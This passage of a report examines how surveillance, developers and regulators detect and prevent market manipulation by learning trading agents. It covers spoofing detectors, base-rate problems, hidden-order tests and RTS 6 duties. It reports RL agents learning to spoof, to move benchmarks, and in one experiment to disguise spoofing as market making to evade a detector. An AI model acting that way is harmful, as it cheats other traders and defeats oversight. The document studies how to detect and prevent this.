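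The appeal is about access to evidence and has not reached the question of manipulation. Jane Street wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and the identities of the other traders. SEBI replies that it has supplied everything it relied on, and that the identities don't matter because it hasn't alleged collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. SEBI had told the tribunal that the matter was still under investigation. Without detailed order data, neither side can convincingly estimate how the index would have moved if Jane Street had not traded.

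SEBI has since brought similar allegations against smaller traders. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes two related entities that allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit on options. Business Today's *SEBI flags prima facie manipulation in Sensex closing auction session* (2026) covers another interim action, in which SEBI blocked two entities over aggressive orders in a closing auction on 13 August 2026, the day their index options expired. If SEBI has the facts right, this case should be easier to judge than Jane Street's, because the orders came just when the closing price determined the options' value. The traders could still answer that they were hedging, and SEBI would then have to compare the size of their orders with the risk those orders were supposed to cover.

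## What can market surveillance see, and how often is it wrong?

Someone has to notice a strategy before anyone can examine its purpose or its effect on prices. Trading firms, brokers, exchanges and regulators use software that searches order records for patterns resembling manipulation. The software has detailed data on orders and cancellations, but not on the reasons for them. Most of its alerts are probably false alarms, but nobody can measure the exact share because there is no complete list of actual manipulation.

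### From an alert to a regulator

The agent described earlier offers 100 shares at $100.01, displays a bid for 1,500 at $100.00, and withdraws the bid once the 100 shares have sold. Its firm's surveillance software receives every order, change, cancellation and trade, with its time and account. Suppose one alert rule flags any order that is at least three times the combined size of the other orders at its price and that the trader cancels within a second of trading on the opposite side. The other bids at $100.00 total 500 shares, so the agent's bid meets the rule and the software alerts an analyst.

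According to *Market Watch 69*, a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, some firms left cancelled and amended orders out of their monitoring. A firm that does this has little chance of finding spoofing. Byrd describes a detector by Leangarun and colleagues that used completed transactions and could find a pump-and-dump, but not spoofing.

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes alerts that did not work as firms assumed, because of faulty installation, software bugs or missing data. An entire segment of a firm's business, such as its orders on one exchange, could go unmonitored. IQ-EQ, a financial services provider, summarises the case of a firm whose faulty system missed potential insider trading in corporate bonds for years. The firm thought the system was effective because it still produced alerts, some of which led to reports.

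If the alert does appear, the analyst replays the order book around it to check whether news arrived before the cancellation, whether the agent replaced the bid with another one nearby, and how often the same sequence has happened before. The analyst closes many alerts at this stage, with a note explaining why the trading looks innocent.

If the analyst is still suspicious, they usually ask the trader or client for an explanation. This is normally the stage at which evidence of intent is gathered, from the trader's answer, chat messages, recorded calls and instructions to programmers. Such evidence helped convict both Coscia and Phillips.

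When the trader is a model, the analyst can only question the people who built and run it. The developer can explain the reward and the test results. The firm may also have kept the agent's inputs, its inventory at the time and a copy of the version that was running, which would let someone rerun the decision under different conditions. But the firm has these records only if it decided in advance to keep them. They also show only what the agent responded to, not what anyone planned.

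In the UK and the EU, a firm must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report, or STOR, once it reasonably suspects market abuse. It doesn't need to prove intent first, so it would be a mistake for the analyst to close the alert just because no message reveals a plan. The FCA has criticised a similar mistake in insider-dealing reviews, where some firms considered reporting only if they found an obvious link between the client and the source of the information.

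In 2025, the FCA received 3,806 of these reports. Only 679 (18%) concerned manipulation, which is fewer than three per working day for all the markets the FCA oversees. Nearly all the others concerned insider dealing. Of the manipulation reports, 449 involved shares and 163 involved commodities. Financial Institutions News (2026) adds that the FCA received 302 "market observations", nearly 200 of them about manipulation.

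The regulator can then combine records from different brokers and exchanges. This helps because a trader may display a large order on one exchange and sell on another, while each broker sees only its own clients and each exchange only its own market. For benchmark manipulation, the regulator also needs to know about the contract that gains from the price movement, which may not appear in any order book. If the case looks serious, investigators can demand the firm's messages and test results.

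The number of alerts is a poor measure of how much manipulation there is. The FCA's *Information on insider dealing* (2023), a response to an information request, explains that the regulator accepts varying levels of false positives from its own alerts and has no target for the share that become cases. Volatile markets and some changes to the settings produce more alerts. One case may come from a single alert or from dozens of alerts and reports.

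### Four warning signs and their innocent explanations

Regulators publish lists of indicators so that firms know what to look for. Four of these indicators recur in descriptions of spoofing, and an honest market maker's trading can show all four.

| Indicator | Why it is suspicious | Why a market maker may show it |
|---|---|---|
| An order that is large compared with the book | A sham order has to be noticed | In a thinly traded share, a normal quote may be most of the book |
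| A short time before cancellation | The longer a sham order waits, the more likely somebody will trade against it | A quote becomes dangerous as soon as news makes it stale |
| A trade on the opposite side before the cancellation | The large order may have attracted the trade | The trade changes the market maker's inventory, so it revises both quotes |
| Frequent repetition | The same coincidence is unlikely to happen hundreds of times | A program quotes in the same way all day |

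A combination of these signs is more informative than any one of them, but it can still mislead, as the third row shows. A market maker that has just sold 100 shares has a good reason to cancel its old bid, because it now wants to buy at a slightly different price. Its next action is more revealing than the cancellation, because an honest market maker usually posts a new bid to keep trading on both sides.

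Repetition is weaker evidence of purpose in software than in a person. A person who cancels a large bid after every small sale has made the same choice many times, which suggests a purpose. A trained policy may repeat itself only because it produces the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, as an honest policy also would. Comparing what the policy does with and without news is therefore more useful than counting repetitions.

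Repetition can still help an investigator decide where to look. WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases* describes how Alan Jukes, a surveillance analyst at the Intercontinental Exchange's European market, noticed in 2011 that one trader was setting off hundreds of alerts a day in crude oil futures. Jukes already suspected that somebody was trying to tilt the market in their favour.

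### What researchers found with account-level data

Researchers rarely get data that identify who placed each order. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, had such data for every intraday order and trade on the Korea Exchange. They looked for orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look unbalanced. Traders placed roughly half of these orders alongside day trading and made substantial extra profits. These traders favoured shares with volatile prices, low market values and less transparent management.

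The best evidence that these orders were shams came from a change in the market's rules. The orders typically sat far from the best price, but under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time, they still created the impression of a large imbalance. When the exchange changed the rule, the orders became far less common. The change was close to running the hidden-order test on a whole market. Traders who wanted their orders to trade would have had much less reason to stop placing them.

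Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, used a Canadian regulator's data on 127 stocks between May 2010 and July 2011. The data covered the Toronto Stock Exchange and five other trading platforms, with a masked identity for each trader. The researchers counted a buy order as potential spoofing if it passed six filters:

1. the trader eventually cancelled it;
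2. its price was higher than the best bid at the time;
3. the trader had placed an order to sell, which the researchers call the genuine order, less than a second earlier;
4. it was larger than the genuine order;
5. the trader cancelled it within a second of the genuine order trading or being withdrawn;
6. the trader did not buy anything during the second in which it was placed.

They used the reverse for sell orders. On average, 128 orders per stock per day passed the filters, but the genuine order traded in only five of those cases. Brogaard and colleagues call the five successful and count the other 123 as attempts. In those 123, the trader also withdrew the supposedly genuine order. A market maker does the same when it cancels both quotes because prices have moved, so some of the "attempts" may be honest.

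Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that market making is very hard to distinguish from spoofing, so they chose strict filters. They also offer two checks. First, market quality was better on days with more market making, which they measured separately, while successful spoofing was associated with higher volatility and wider effective spreads. Second, in the five days after the SEC announced legal action over manipulation, potential spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that were also listed in the US, compared with stocks listed only in Canada. Honest traders had less reason than spoofers to react.

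The checks make it likely that the filters catch a good deal of real spoofing, but they work on averages and can't show whether any particular order was a sham. The second check also depends on traders following enforcement news. A policy trained only on prices and orders would keep trading the same way unless somebody at the firm intervened.

The Korean and Canadian studies use the word "spoofing" for different kinds of orders, so their counts can't be combined into an estimate of how common spoofing is. The Korean orders were far from the best price, whereas the Canadian filters count only orders that improve on it. Five successful orders per stock per day would be about 600 a day across the Canadian sample if every stock traded actively, while UK firms' suspicious-order reports covered fewer than three suspected cases of manipulation per working day. One report can cover many orders, and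 the markets and years differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how much evidence each method requires.

Another approach is to check whether a trader would gain from spoofing a given order book before looking for a culprit. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) compares a buyer's expected cost of buying immediately, waiting, and waiting while displaying a sell order that makes the market look weaker. If the third option is cheapest, even after allowing for the chance that the sell order trades, the buyer would gain from spoofing. Fabre and Challet, whose use of order-by-order data Nandi and colleagues mention, have also studied how far an order book can be spoofed.

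This approach suits learning agents because training steers them towards whatever is profitable. A regulator can use it to decide which stocks and times of day to watch. But a profitable opportunity to spoof is not evidence that anyone took it, so the regulator would still have to examine the orders.

### Detectors learn from the people who were caught

A program that learns to recognise manipulation needs examples of orders that somebody has reliably labelled as manipulative or honest, and there are very few. Do and Putniņš used prosecuted cases. Anne Zhao's thesis, *Machine learning approaches for market manipulation detection in surveillance systems*, was written with the French financial regulator and focused on layering. It used historical orders and manipulation cases that the regulator had documented. Zhao lists scarce labels and changing behaviour among the main difficulties.

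Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, because they overrepresent people whose trading was conspicuous enough to attract investigation and whose messages or colleagues helped to prove intent. Learned strategies may look different. Almost none of Coscia's large orders traded, while the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model sometimes did better when its large order filled. A learned strategy can still resemble a known one. Byrd's recogniser, trained on a hand-written spoofer, gave the profit-only learner a high score, but both traded in the same simulated market and had much the same choices.

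Examples labelled honest are unreliable too. A regulator may have brought no case about a day's trading because nothing happened or because nobody noticed. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests a detector against dates from documented enforcement cases in two jurisdictions and treats all other days as unverified. The test can measure how many known cases the detector finds, but an alert on an unverified day could be a false alarm or previously unknown manipulation.

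Simulations avoid the problem because the researcher knows which trader is the manipulator. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) used an artificial market with 1,000 traders who follow their own estimates of value, 100 who respond to pressure in the order book, and one spoofer, so every spoofing episode has a correct label. But the detector learns to recognise the spoofer that the researchers designed, among honest traders who are simpler than real ones.

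Byrd mentions a study in which researchers tried to prepare a detector for manipulators that change their tactics. They trained the detector and a simulated spoofer against each other, so that each had to respond to the other's improvements. That should produce a more robust detector than training on a fixed list of old cases, but its developers would still have to check it against real trading, where the labels are missing.

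### Why a good detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Suppose one trading session in 10,000 is manipulative. A detector catches 95% of the manipulative sessions and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the honest ones. In a million sessions, it produces these results:

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are correct. The detector flags only a small fraction of honest sessions, but there are so many of them that false alerts far outnumber correct ones.

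Finding all 100 manipulative sessions would raise the share of correct alerts only to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one honest session in 10,500. Byrd's recogniser came close to that rate, but only in an easy test.

Having analysts review the alerts raises the share that are correct. If they dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the correct alerts, about 500 false alarms and 86 correct alerts remain, so roughly one in seven is correct. But analysts have to spend time reviewing all 10,094 alerts, and the process misses 14 or 15 of the 100 manipulative sessions instead of five.

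The result also depends on how common manipulation is, which nobody knows. If one session in 100 were manipulative, about half of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Alerts are much more likely to be correct when a firm studies an agent already under suspicion than when it searches the whole market, because manipulation is more likely to begin with.

Some honest traders set off false alarms repeatedly, so investigators can't rule them out by waiting for several alerts about the same trader. That would work if false alarms fell on honest traders at random. In TradeGauntlet, the simulated market of Nandi and colleagues, a learned detector flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. If each session were a trading day, that market maker would set off about 37 false alarms a year.

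The same study ran 1,680 simulated sessions in which language models traded on legitimate tasks. Every conduct alert in them was a self-match, meaning the model had traded against its own earlier order. A self-match can resemble wash trading, so a firm should look into it, but it may also be accidental.

Firms can reduce false alarms by adjusting their thresholds, but they may then miss more manipulation. Markets Media's *A closer look at effective surveillance* quotes the FCA's view that popular "out of the box" settings, or alert volumes similar to other firms', won't necessarily satisfy the Market Abuse Regulation. A threshold that suits human traders may be useless for an agent that revises its orders hundreds of times a minute. The firm has to test the setting on the agent's own trading, including sessions where the firm knows why the orders changed.

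### What regulators were warning of and using in 2026

The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) warns that current systems may fail to recognise manipulation that emerges unintentionally when many AI agents interact. It mentions spoofing, collusion, insider trading and pump-and-dump schemes. In one example, a firm tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent starts a pump-and-dump that nobody requested. It also raises the possibility of strategies that human analysts cannot detect.

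According to Mondaq, the scan is dated 10 June 2026 and is neither guidance nor a prediction. Simulations by Byrd and by Shearer and Rauterberg provide good support for the scan's scenario of unintended manipulation, but its idea of undetectable strategies is more speculative. The spoofing that Byrd's agent learned was easy to recognise with complete data. A real regulator would have found it harder to decide which of thousands of similar alerts to pursue.

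Surveillance also has more ordinary weaknesses. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (March 2026) still found incomplete data, poorly calibrated alerts and weak testing of surveillance models at some firms. At such a firm, even a known kind of manipulation by an agent could go unnoticed.

In South Korea, the financial regulator warned in April about manipulation through automated cryptocurrency trading, including spoofing. BrokersView (2026) reports that orders sent through programming interfaces made up about 30% of the country's cryptocurrency trading. The warning concerned cases the regulator had already identified and was not specifically about learning agents. The Financial Services Commission's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023) had earlier set out a system for registering traders who use high-frequency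 algorithms in the stock market. Registration makes it easier to find the people who can explain an algorithm's orders.

Regulators are also adopting AI. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told a congressional hearing on 16 April 2026 that the agency was using AI and automation to monitor its markets. FedScoop reports that a member of Congress had asked how the CFTC could remain effective with 20% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* covers later remarks by Selig about the project. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes how the UK's FCA uses advanced analytics to look for market abuse.

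These AI tools can help a small staff sort through alerts, but they are limited by the same shortage of labelled cases and the same base-rate problem as any other detector. A tool that generates more alerts may achieve very little if nobody is available to investigate them.

Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies are using AI to monitor communication and exposures, meaning the positions through which a firm could gain or lose. Monitoring messages will help less when the trader is a learned policy, but regulators can still examine the firm's positions, which can show that an agent's losing trades were raising the value of a much larger contract.

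## What can developers check before an agent trades?

Before an agent trades, its developer can check whether its profits depend on misleading other traders, but only in a simulated market where those traders react to its orders. The developer can run the same simulated morning twice, hiding the agent's orders in one run, or train a second agent with a different reward and compare the two agents. The main weakness is that simulated traders may not react to a sham order as real ones would.

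### Why recorded prices are not enough

The most common way to test a trading strategy is to replay recorded market data, according to *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019). A program feeds a day's recorded orders into a simulated exchange in their original sequence, and the agent adds its own. If the agent buys all the shares at the best ask, a good replay removes them from the book. But the recorded traders don't react to the agent's trades, because their orders are fixed in advance.

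Balch and colleagues placed large market orders in a replay of recorded trading and in a simulation with 100 traders who could respond. The price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path in the replay, but settled at a new level in the simulation.

Replay is even less suitable for detecting spoofing, because the other traders can't react to sham orders, so those orders can't earn anything or hurt anyone. Training on replay is also dangerous in a less obvious way, because if unfilled orders cost nothing, the reward doesn't discourage the agent from posting large ones at random, and other traders may react to them in a live market.

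Researchers still use replay in 2026. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) acknowledges that its replay leaves out how other participants adjust their quotes. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) has the same limitation, except that one added agent adapts to the market makers' quotes, so a spoofer in that market could mislead only that agent.

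A simulation can also fail this test if its traders react to the wrong things. The 100 traders in Balch and colleagues' simulation respond to the prices on offer, but they estimate the stock's value from their own information, so a large bid doesn't change their estimates. The simulated market in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* is more suitable. Some of its traders respond to order-book imbalance, so a large order can influence them without being filled.

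### How realistic are reactive simulators?

In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five neural networks that generate artificial order flow and had learned only to predict the next message in a stream of real orders. For five Nasdaq stocks, the researchers added a series of 100 market orders to the artificial flow and measured how far the price moved.

All five models reacted, but not quite as real markets do. Quadrupling the size of a large order roughly doubles its effect on the price in real markets, but multiplied it by between 2.4 and 5.4 in the models. The effect of a real order also fades after the trading stops, typically to about half its peak, whereas the researchers found no fading in any of the models. They tentatively attribute this to the models' short memory.

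A simulator with this flaw would make the manipulative round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied look more profitable than it is, because the price would stay high until the agent sold. The developer might then get a false alarm, or train an agent to use a strategy that loses money in practice.

The evidence has a larger gap for spoofing. Nigmatulin and colleagues used orders that traded immediately, so a model could do well on their benchmark and still react unrealistically to a large order that sits unfilled and is then cancelled. A developer can partly compensate by using several simulators and running a hand-written spoofer in each, as Byrd did before training an agent. If a known spoofer can't make money in a simulator, the absence of spoofing by the agent there is very weak evidence that it won't spoof in a real market.

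### A test procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of the experiments and legal arguments described so far. No regulator prescribes it.

1. Train the agent in a reactive market, save a copy, and record its orders and profits over many simulated days.
2. Run the saved copy through the same days with its waiting orders hidden from the other traders. Then train a new agent from scratch with its orders hidden.
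3. Remove any outside contract from the reward, train another agent, and compare its trades with the original's.
4. Split the original agent's profit between its large orders, its small orders on the other side of the book, and any outside contract.
5. Look for the situations in which the agent's behaviour changes.
6. Ask for a business reason for the behaviour that would still hold if nobody misread the orders.

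Hiding the orders should change only what the other traders see. A simulator can therefore keep each hidden order in its place in the queue but omit the order from the other traders' data. Nigmatulin and colleagues did something similar in their "blind" runs, where the added orders traded normally but the model generating everyone else's orders received no information about them.

The two runs should also use the same random numbers. Balch and colleagues built their simulator so that each background trader draws the same sequence whether or not the tested agent places its order. Any difference between the runs then comes from that order and not from luck.

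Step 2 includes a new agent because the saved copy may keep posting large orders even when they no longer earn anything.

Removing the contract in step 3 would also make an honest hedge disappear. A useful extra test keeps the contract but settles it at the closing price from a matching run in which the agent didn't trade, so the agent has the same obligations but can't change what the contract pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent must deliver 10,000 shares to a client at the closing price, while another holds a contract that pays the closing price on 50,000 shares. Both originally buy 10,000 shares just before the close. Under the new settlement rule, the first might still buy 9,800 because it needs the shares. If the second buys only 300, it was evidently buying to raise the price.

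For step 5, the developer can show the agent pairs of situations that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent holds shares to sell, whether the order book is already buy-heavy, or whether news has just arrived. The pairs should include unusual conditions, because if an agent spoofs only when the market is quiet, its average behaviour may look legitimate.

Developers should be able to test the business reason in step 6 against the agent's behaviour. If the developer says the agent posts large bids to rebuild its holdings, the agent should post them mainly when its holdings are low, benefit when the bids fill, and usually replace the ones it cancels. The developer should write down the reason before seeing the results, because it is easy to invent one that fits them afterwards.

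### A worrying result and a reassuring one

Suppose a developer tests two agents over 400 simulated days. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Worrying agent | Reassuring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily profit, orders visible | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit from small sales | $10,600 | $2,100 |
| Profit from large bids | −$600 | $1,900 |
| Average daily profit of the same copy, orders hidden | −$1,500 | $3,700 |
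| Extra daily loss to traders who read the book when orders are visible | $70,000 | $200 |
| Large bids per hour when holding shares to sell | 40 | 12 |
| Large bids per hour when holding none | 1 | 15 |
| Large bids withdrawn and not replaced after a small sale, without news | 96% | 8% |
| Large bids per hour from a new agent trained with orders hidden | 1 | 13 |

The agent that raises concern loses money on its large bids and makes all its profit from its small sales. The profit disappears when nobody can see the bids, and an agent trained with hidden bids rarely places large ones. A business reason that fits these results would be hard to find.

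The reassuring agent earns money from both sides of its trading and places large bids most often when it has no shares, but it still earns $300 a day more when its orders are visible. If the daily difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of $2,000, the standard error over 400 days is $2,000 / √400 = $100, so the $300 is probably real. Without matched runs, the developer might miss it, because if daily profits have a standard deviation of $20,000, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 400 days is about $1,400.

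The developer should find out where the $300 comes from. If the visible bids attract sellers who trade with them, the agent is honestly advertising that it wants to buy. If the bids raise the price it gets for its small sales, the agent may be doing, on a smaller scale, what the worrying agent does. No obvious threshold marks where such a gain becomes manipulation, and most real results would probably fall between the two columns.

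### Design choices and their costs

Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that developers need to design reward functions carefully. One option is to train the agent with its orders hidden throughout, so that it never profits from misleading anyone. But it would never learn that its large orders can move the price against it, and might trade badly in a live market. Its visible orders could still mislead other traders by accident.

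If an agent manages an outside contract, the developer can reward it for reducing risk and leave the contract's payout out of the reward. If the firm must deliver 10,000 shares, the reward could include a penalty proportional to (shares held − 10,000)². This gives the agent a reason to buy the shares but no direct reason to raise the closing price. However, somebody has to choose the target, and the agent can't look for a cheaper way to hedge.

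Withholding information from the agent is less reliable. If the developer hides the contract but leaves its payout in the reward, and the contract always gains from a higher price during training, the agent can still learn to push the price up. If the contract is equally likely to gain from a rise or a fall, and the agent can't infer which, pushing the price either way earns nothing on average. However, an agent that doesn't know the firm's positions can't hedge them. It might also trade against another of the firm's agents, which can look like wash trading.

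Taking order-book imbalance out of the agent's inputs wouldn't prevent spoofing either, since Byrd's agent learned to spoof without that input.

A limit on order size makes it harder to display false demand, but an agent limited to 500 shares per order can still do so by posting three such orders at neighbouring prices, which is called layering. The limit should therefore cover everything the agent displays on one side of the book. Similarly, to prevent erroneous orders, the European Securities and Markets Authority tells firms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to apply volume limits to a whole order as well as to the pieces into which an algorithm splits it. However, a strict limit would also stop an honest market maker from offering to trade in large amounts.

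Requiring orders to stay in the book for a minimum time makes spoofing riskier, but it also exposes market makers to losses when news makes their quotes stale. A narrower control would block the agent from cancelling a large order for one second after it makes a small trade on the other side, unless related prices had moved. Honest market makers would lose less from this rule, though they sometimes have good reason to revise their quotes after a trade. An agent might also learn to wait slightly more than a second before cancelling.

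Penalising an agent with a learned recogniser, as Byrd did, creates a similar incentive to find whatever the recogniser misses. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an experiment in which a model that generated orders learned both to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as market making. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from Wang and Wellman, who found that a spoofer could adapt to evade successively better detectors but became less effective as it did so. A developer who trains with a recogniser should therefore test the finished agent with a different one. For the same reason, it is better to keep some of the hidden-order tests out of training.

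### What the rules require

The EU and the UK have closely related technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm, both known as RTS 6. The EU version began as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), and the UK version appears in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

Under the UK text, a firm's development and testing methods must ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", obeys the exchange's rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from its live systems. It can use an exchange's or software vendor's environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment.

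Before deployment, the firm must also limit the algorithm's orders, positions and number of trading venues. Automatic controls must block unusually large orders and excessive messaging. These controls can restrain a malfunctioning agent, but an agent that spoofs successfully may stay within all of them.

The rule against unintended behaviour is more relevant, though it is hard to apply to a learning agent. If the firm's only stated intention is to make money, a profitable spoofing strategy does what the firm asked. The rule is meaningful only if the firm has described acceptable trading in more detail, for example by saying that the agent should place large orders only if they are meant to be filled.

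RTS 6 doesn't explicitly require a simulator in which other traders react, but the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, comes close to reading that requirement into it. In *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the AFM reasons that people may be unable to predict a complex algorithm's behaviour by inspecting it, so firms may have to test it in many scenarios. The test environment must then be realistic enough to capture the algorithm's effects on other algorithms. When trading firms told the AFM that their surveillance would catch any misconduct, it replied that they must still make sure beforehand that their algorithms behave properly.

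### Retraining after deployment

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the developer tested. An agent that keeps learning may develop a spoofing strategy after passing every test. In 2023, the AFM asked when a retrained algorithm becomes a new one, but left the question open.

According to ESMA's 2026 briefing, firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, meaning one that may alter its behaviour, risk or compliance. The briefing recommends that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, but the underlying duties in RTS 6 are binding.

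When deciding whether to retest an updated agent, a firm should compare it with the last version that passed the full tests, because small changes can add up. Suppose an agent withdraws 10% of its large bids after a small sale, and each weekly update raises that share by two percentage points. The share reaches 62% after 26 weeks, but a firm that retests only when a single update changes it by at least five points will never retest.

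The safest arrangement is to stop the live agent from learning, train its replacement separately, and test the replacement before switching. However, the live agent then adapts more slowly when the market changes.

### What trading firms do

The AFM studied a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms in 2022. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for trading shares and futures included some machine learning, but mostly to predict prices. Programmers had written the rules for what to do with each prediction. The AFM warned that algorithms might learn to manipulate markets. That warning concerned RL, which none of the firms used, though most expected it to become promising.

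Firms have since moved closer to using such agents. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, spoke to its members about how they use AI. Its *AI in Trading* (February 2026) reports that firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger systems, such as forecasting prices or choosing where to send orders, and that no current system trades with full autonomy. In one illustrative case, a firm uses RL to improve execution and adjust the prices it quotes to clients, while separate controls check every order before it reaches the market.

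In another case, two firms use RL agents as market makers in corporate bonds. The FMSB accepts that such an agent could discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders improves its chance of trading. It recommends independent controls that detect prohibited patterns, and a named person responsible for each agent. It generally prefers monitoring what models do to trying to explain their internal decisions. That is sensible for complex models, but a firm that monitors only orders can't tell whether they would have been profitable if nobody had reacted to them. The AFM expects firms to be able to explain why they sent their orders.

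The FMSB's account comes from the industry and doesn't count how many firms use RL. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 72% of the proprietary traders in its survey used AI or planned to within a year, but that figure covers AI in general.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about testing. It examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some put a lot of effort into simulation, while others used unsophisticated tests or considered too few market conditions. Some firms mainly tested whether the algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after the trades. The FCA told firms to consider misconduct throughout development and testing.

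Several practices that the FCA praises would do little to reveal spoofing. Some firms test their algorithms on recorded periods of market stress, which can show whether an algorithm copes with a crash but not whether its orders mislead anyone. Firms also begin live trading with small pilot trades, which they examine closely. These trades may be too small to influence other traders, so an agent could pass this stage and start manipulating the market only when the firm lets it place larger orders.

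Other practices would be more useful. Many firms keep an inventory that describes each algorithm's intended behaviour, which gives testers something to compare with the results. At some firms, compliance staff question developers about how an algorithm will behave before approving it, but at others they didn't know enough about the technology to challenge the developers effectively. Firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

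The FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback. It also used attestations with two of them to make sure they made the necessary improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

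## What rules could replace intent, and who would answer for the agent?

The most promising replacement for intent is a duty on firms to take reasonable steps to stop their trading agents from manipulating the market, with fairly small penalties for failure. Prosecutors could still use the existing intent-based rules against people who manipulate deliberately. The duty would still need a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on purpose, and nobody has measured whether it would discourage honest market making. Other proposals would make exchanges pay for some of the harm, or change how markets work so that sham orders are less profitable.

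### Defining manipulation without purpose

Rauterberg argues that markets would benefit from rules that are "more agnostic to participants' intent" and that directly promote market quality. Some learned strategies closely resemble deliberate manipulation but lack the usual signs of wrongdoing, so a law that depends on those signs will not cover them. Rauterberg cites the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher among those who doubt that manipulation law suits traders that use such strategies.

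One solution is a rule that describes the forbidden conduct. It might prohibit any strategy that is profitable only because its displayed orders mislead other traders, or only because its trades move a price on which the firm's other contracts depend. Such a rule would cover both Byrd's spoofing agent and the agents that learned to trade at a loss to move a benchmark. It would help most with open-market manipulation, because every trade is real and American courts have little to condemn except the trader's purpose.

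Critics could fairly object that a firm can't be sure in advance what the rule allows. Whether a strategy is profitable "only because" it misleads others depends on what would have happened if it hadn't misled them, and a regulator's simulation may produce a different result from the firm's. But a firm can at least run such a test before it trades, whereas it can't test what a jury will infer about intent. The uncertainty is still a good reason to limit the rule to civil penalties. In Coscia's case, the criminal spoofing ban survived a vagueness challenge partly because it requires intent.

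Lawmakers could instead define manipulation by its harm to the market, such as less accurate prices or more expensive trading. This would cover new strategies that lawmakers had not foreseen. But an honest investor who sells in a hurry can do the same harm, so the law would have to excuse some harmful trades. If it excused those with a legitimate reason, the firm's purpose would matter again as part of its defence, much as it does in EU law. A harm test would also have to count losses outside the market, or it would miss benchmark manipulation. A conduct-based rule seems better for learning agents, mainly because a developer can check for the conduct before anybody loses money.

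### Why the usual standards of fault work badly

Besides defining what is forbidden, the law must set how much fault makes a firm liable. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that the three usual standards all work badly for automated trading.

An intent test works when a program is obviously meant to deceive. Trillium Brokerage Services, for instance, used fast algorithms to spoof 46,000 times over several weeks. The test works less well when a legitimate strategy disrupts the market as a side effect. The cheapest way for an algorithm to seek the best trades may be to flood an exchange with orders and cancel nearly all of them. Yadav describes a case in which Citadel Securities sent Nasdaq 65,000 orders for shares of Penn National Gaming in under a minute, and none of them traded. Citadel said its bursts of orders were a mistake, and regulators accepted the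 explanation.

**Negligence** asks whether the firm took reasonable care. Yadav objects that firms write trading programs in advance for conditions nobody can fully predict, so even careful firms make errors. If the law excuses many errors, firms have little reason to prevent them. If it excuses only a few, small errors can still spread across exchanges within seconds, and firms may take bigger risks to recover what they spent on precautions.

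**Strict liability** makes the firm pay no matter how careful it was. A toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can set money aside for claims, but a trading firm can't predict how far an error will spread. Yadav adds that if even a minor mistake might bankrupt the firm, the firm has less reason to avoid risky strategies that pay well.

These arguments are convincing for crashes and runaway programs but weaker for learned spoofing, because a developer can look for spoofing in a simulator. The harm also builds up over thousands of small episodes, which gives the firm time to notice and stop it.

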